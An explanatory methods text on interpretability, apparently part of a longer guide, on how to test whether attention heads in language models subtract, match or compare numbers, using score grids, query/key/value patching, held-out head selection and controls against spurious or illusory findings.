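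The relevant measure is therefore the difference between the number's score and the sink's, which here equals a − b. Researchers can miss it if they examine one pair of tokens at a time. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) note this limitation of their own analysis in *HeadVis*, a tool for exploring attention heads. A head can follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" just by scoring A higher, and researchers can't see that rule from any single pair.

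The vectors that the head fetches matter too. If w is the weight on the number, the head's output is

v(sink) + w · (v(number) − v(sink))

If the two values are equal, the output is the same for every w. If the number's value contains b, the output depends on more than the difference. Suppose the number's value is b and the sink's value is 0. For (7, 5) and (57, 55), the weight is 0.88 both times, but the outputs are 4.4 and 48.4. An experimenter should run the grid on both the weights and the output, because here only the weights pass the diagonal test.

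### Matching without subtracting

A head can also pass the diagonal test by checking whether two numbers are equal. Such a head could represent 100 different numbers as points 3.6 degrees apart on a unit circle, using each number's point as both its query and its key. The score is then the cosine of the angle between the two points, which is 1 when the numbers are equal and at most 0.998 when they are not.

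A third dimension lets the head attend to the first token when no number matches. Its entry is 1 in every query, 0 in every number's key, and 0.999 in the first token's key, where the other entries are 0. The first token then scores 0.999, which is higher than the score of any number except an exact match. If we multiply all scores by 10,000, a matching number gets a weight of 0.99995 against the first token, and a neighbouring number gets 0.00006. So if the arithmetic is precise enough, two dimensions are enough to find a duplicate among 100 numbers, and three are enough to also ignore the numbers that don't match.

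The matching head's score depends only on a − b (going around the circle), but it is the same for (7, 5) and (5, 7) and peaks at zero. On a grid of scores for each a and b, reading across the diagonals shows a peak for equality, a step for order, and a steady rise for subtraction. Another test is to replace the numbers with names. The matching head works just as well with the 100 items placed around the circle in random order, because equality doesn't require any order, but a head that subtracts would fail.

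A head can also compare two items by attending to the one that doesn't match, so an experimenter who looked only for attention to the matching item would miss the comparison. Luger and colleagues found such a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as "all cities in" some country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are slightly similar, with an average cosine of 0.17. The head's matrices change this to −0.47 between the country's query and its cities' keys, while the cosine for cities elsewhere stays near 0.

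Haiku's boundary heads are matching heads with an offset. A single boundary head detects a particular difference but does not subtract in the strict sense, because it can give two unequal differences the same score. If any part of this mechanism subtracts, it is the group of heads, whose outputs together represent the number of characters remaining.

### Patching queries, keys and values separately

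A grid shows what a measurement depends on. To find out where the dependence arises, a researcher can take two runs and move the query, key and value from one into the other separately. Suppose the target run has a = 50 and b = 40, and the source run has a = 90 and b = 20. Let the query side contain a and the key side b. The table shows which difference the model should end up with under three accounts:

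| Taken from the source run | Head subtracts in its score | Key already contains the difference | Head copies b and later layers subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Query | 90 − 40 = 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Key | 50 − 20 = 30 | 70 | 10 |
| Query and key | 90 − 20 = 70 | 70 | 10 |
| Value, with weights frozen | 10 | 10 | 50 − 20 = 30 |

The numbers are chosen so that every possible transfer gives a different result. The last row assumes that, in the first two accounts, later layers read the difference from the weights alone. To tell whether addition in the residual stream or an MLP computes the difference, one can patch the value again and check whether the difference exists before the MLP or only after it.

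Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, ran almost exactly this sequence, though for a match and not a subtraction. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both images and text, a strip of panels that each contained a shape and a letter. The question was, for example, "What is the letter inside the star?" The source run had a different image and asked about a different shape, such as a heart. They changed attention at the token that names the shape:

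- With the queries of eight heads from the source, the model gave the letter inside its own heart in 81.0% of cases.
- With the keys of eight heads from the source, it looked for a star but used the source's layout in 83.1% of cases.
- With both, it went to the panel that was correct in the source, and read the letter there from its own image, in 95.0% of cases.
- With the image *values* of 16 heads from the source and the weights unchanged, it kept its original answer in 95.4% of cases.

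These results show that the queries contain the request, the keys contain the layout, and the match takes place in the scores. In 8.1% of cases, however, the patched queries sent the model to the location of the source's answer, so some queries must already contain a location.

In many models, several heads share the same keys. In Qwen3-VL-8B, four heads share each set, so overwriting one head's keys would affect all four. Gandikota and colleagues instead used the source's keys to recalculate the scores of one head at a time, which left the other heads unchanged.

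The final step is to check whether a change in a or b affects the answer through the attention weights. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes two tests. The first patches an earlier component while freezing the chosen heads' attention, and the effect should disappear if it needs those weights. The second, called replay, puts only the changed attention into an otherwise untouched run, and the effect should return if the weights are enough to produce it. A head that subtracts in its score should show both results.

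### Choosing heads and controls

A model has so many heads that some will look by chance as if they subtract. Gandikota and colleagues screened 1,152 heads. A test with a 1% false positive rate would pick out about 12 of them even if none did anything relevant.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known example of this mistake. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights. Some of the model's internal activity correlated with whether film reviews were positive, and a probe could predict whether a review was positive better than chance.

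Screening every head is a reasonable way to find candidates, but it is a mistake to report their effect on the same prompts used to choose them. Gandikota and colleagues ranked heads on 200 pairs of runs, chose how many to keep on another 100, and measured the effect on 500 new pairs. They fixed the selection rule beforehand and compared the result with random heads from the same layers. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) also uses separate names and sentence templates for choosing heads and measuring their effect, so that the heads can't succeed by responding to familiar wording.

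*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) controls for the content of a patch by also patching from a prompt that follows the same rule as the intended source but contains different tokens. Any effect that remains can't depend on the particular tokens. For subtraction, one could patch from (57, 55) into (7, 5). Both pairs differ by 2, so the result should not change. One could also repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights.

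Researchers can reach different conclusions about the same model depending on the settings they use to find circuits. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran thousands of combinations of published settings on one task in GPT-2 small. Pairs of combinations led to different summary claims 73.2% of the time. About 48% of combinations located the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones. Some of this disagreement came from comparing circuits of different sizes, but claims about the layers still differed 27.1% of the time among circuits of equal size. The study covers one small model and one task, and the circuits did agree more often than random ones of the same size. Still, the results are a good reason to retest a claim about subtraction with a different metric and a different way of removing components.

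### Narrow prompts

A head's behavior on a test prompt may be only a small part of what it does. Luger and colleagues looked again at one of the heads from the line-breaking study, which attends from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends between the parts of long words and of years. For example, Haiku splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. The feature pairs behind its score suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

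Earlier work had linked another head to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained such a question. The head seems to help the model repeat relevant content from earlier in the text, which includes picking an answer.

A good reason to use narrow prompts is that nobody can vary two numbers independently in ordinary text. Luger and colleagues needed artificial sentences to discover the head that attends to foreign cities, and its pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. In one passage about Zambia, the words "Ivory Coast" attended strongly to the word "a" because an earlier head had written information about Zambia there. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Controlled prompts can show that a head subtracts under certain conditions, but tests on ordinary text are also needed to show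 that subtraction is the head's function.

### When a learned direction does too much

Methods such as distributed alignment search can find a direction that changes the answer even though the model doesn't normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this can happen. For example, an internal state might have two entries. The first is +1 if a > b and −1 otherwise, but nothing in the model uses it. The second affects the answer but is always 0 in normal runs.

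Suppose the source state is (1, 0) and the target state is (−1, 0). If we replace the whole target state with the source state, the second entry stays 0 and the answer doesn't change. If we patch only along the diagonal direction (1, 1), the target becomes (0, 1). The second entry is now active and the answer changes, so it would look as if we had found where the model stores the comparison.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing every learned patch with a patch of the whole state at the same place. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the answer in the opposite direction. In the example, patching the other diagonal gives (0, −1), and the two effects cancel.

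Such excesses are common. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as changing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to the training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. Most of it disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of changing the whole input. When they patched earlier in the network, much of the excess came through attention, because the patch changed where later heads attended.

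By this standard, the direction that Hindupur and colleagues learned at the first number should be interpreted cautiously, because they also trained it to make the predicted answer more likely. They note that patching part of a state can have a larger effect than patching the whole, and that learned directions may exploit shortcuts. Learning a direction is still defensible because a single neuron is rarely dedicated to a quantity, so researchers have to search for how the model represents it. Hindupur and colleagues also supported their account with evidence from attention heads and individual neurons. Researchers disagree about how serious the general problem is. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that others dispute whether the best-known case of a dormant pathway is an illusion.

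### Repair, and parts that are sufficient but not necessary

Removing a head that subtracts may not change the model's answer. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one layer of attention heads, a later layer often seems to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for single heads and found it common in later layers but imperfect. A drop in accuracy after ablation is still informative, but it may understate what the head does.

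Patching can show that a route is sufficient even when the model doesn't need it. Gandikota and colleagues found 32 heads that read the letter from the chosen panel. When they let only these heads see the image while the model produced its answer (along with the token that names the shape), the model was right in 95.1% of cases. But when they blocked these heads from the image and left everything else unchanged, it was still right in 88.2%. Accuracy fell to 2.6% only when they also blocked a second route, through the tokens between the question and the answer.

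Another group of heads in the same model carries the location of the panel to the point where the answer begins. Blocking their attention to the text left the answer unchanged in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% for random heads, so the model's answers depend on this group.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) tests separately what a head's output represents, whether restoring the head should help, and whether removing more and more such heads changes the model's behaviour. A researcher who has only used patching can still claim that the model *can* subtract by a certain route. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind every causal claim of this kind and test at least one of them.

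### Four claims and the evidence they need

The table lists the minimum evidence needed for each of four claims about a head that receives a on the query side and b on the key side. Each claim also requires choosing the head on one set of prompts and testing it on another.

| Claim | Least evidence | What weights contribute | What query-key measures contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head attends to b | A high weight on b across varied prompts | Enough for this claim | Which parts of the query and key produce the weight |
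| The head matches a with b | A grid with a peak at a = b, or at another fixed relation; patching the query or key alone changes the result as predicted | The peak, if the head has somewhere else to attend | Whether the score depends on the pair or on one item alone |
| The head orders a and b | A grid with both orders and close pairs; the result switches at a = b and ignores the size of the gap; the same patches | The switch, though a subtraction with weights near 0 or 1 looks alike | Whether the score jumps at a = b or keeps growing with the gap |
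| The head subtracts b from a | A grid with equal results along each diagonal and a steady rise across them, for both signs; the same patches; an output that carries the difference and stops doing so when the weights are frozen | Whether the difference survives the softmax, and over what range | Equal and opposite effects of a and b on the contrast with a fixed alternative |
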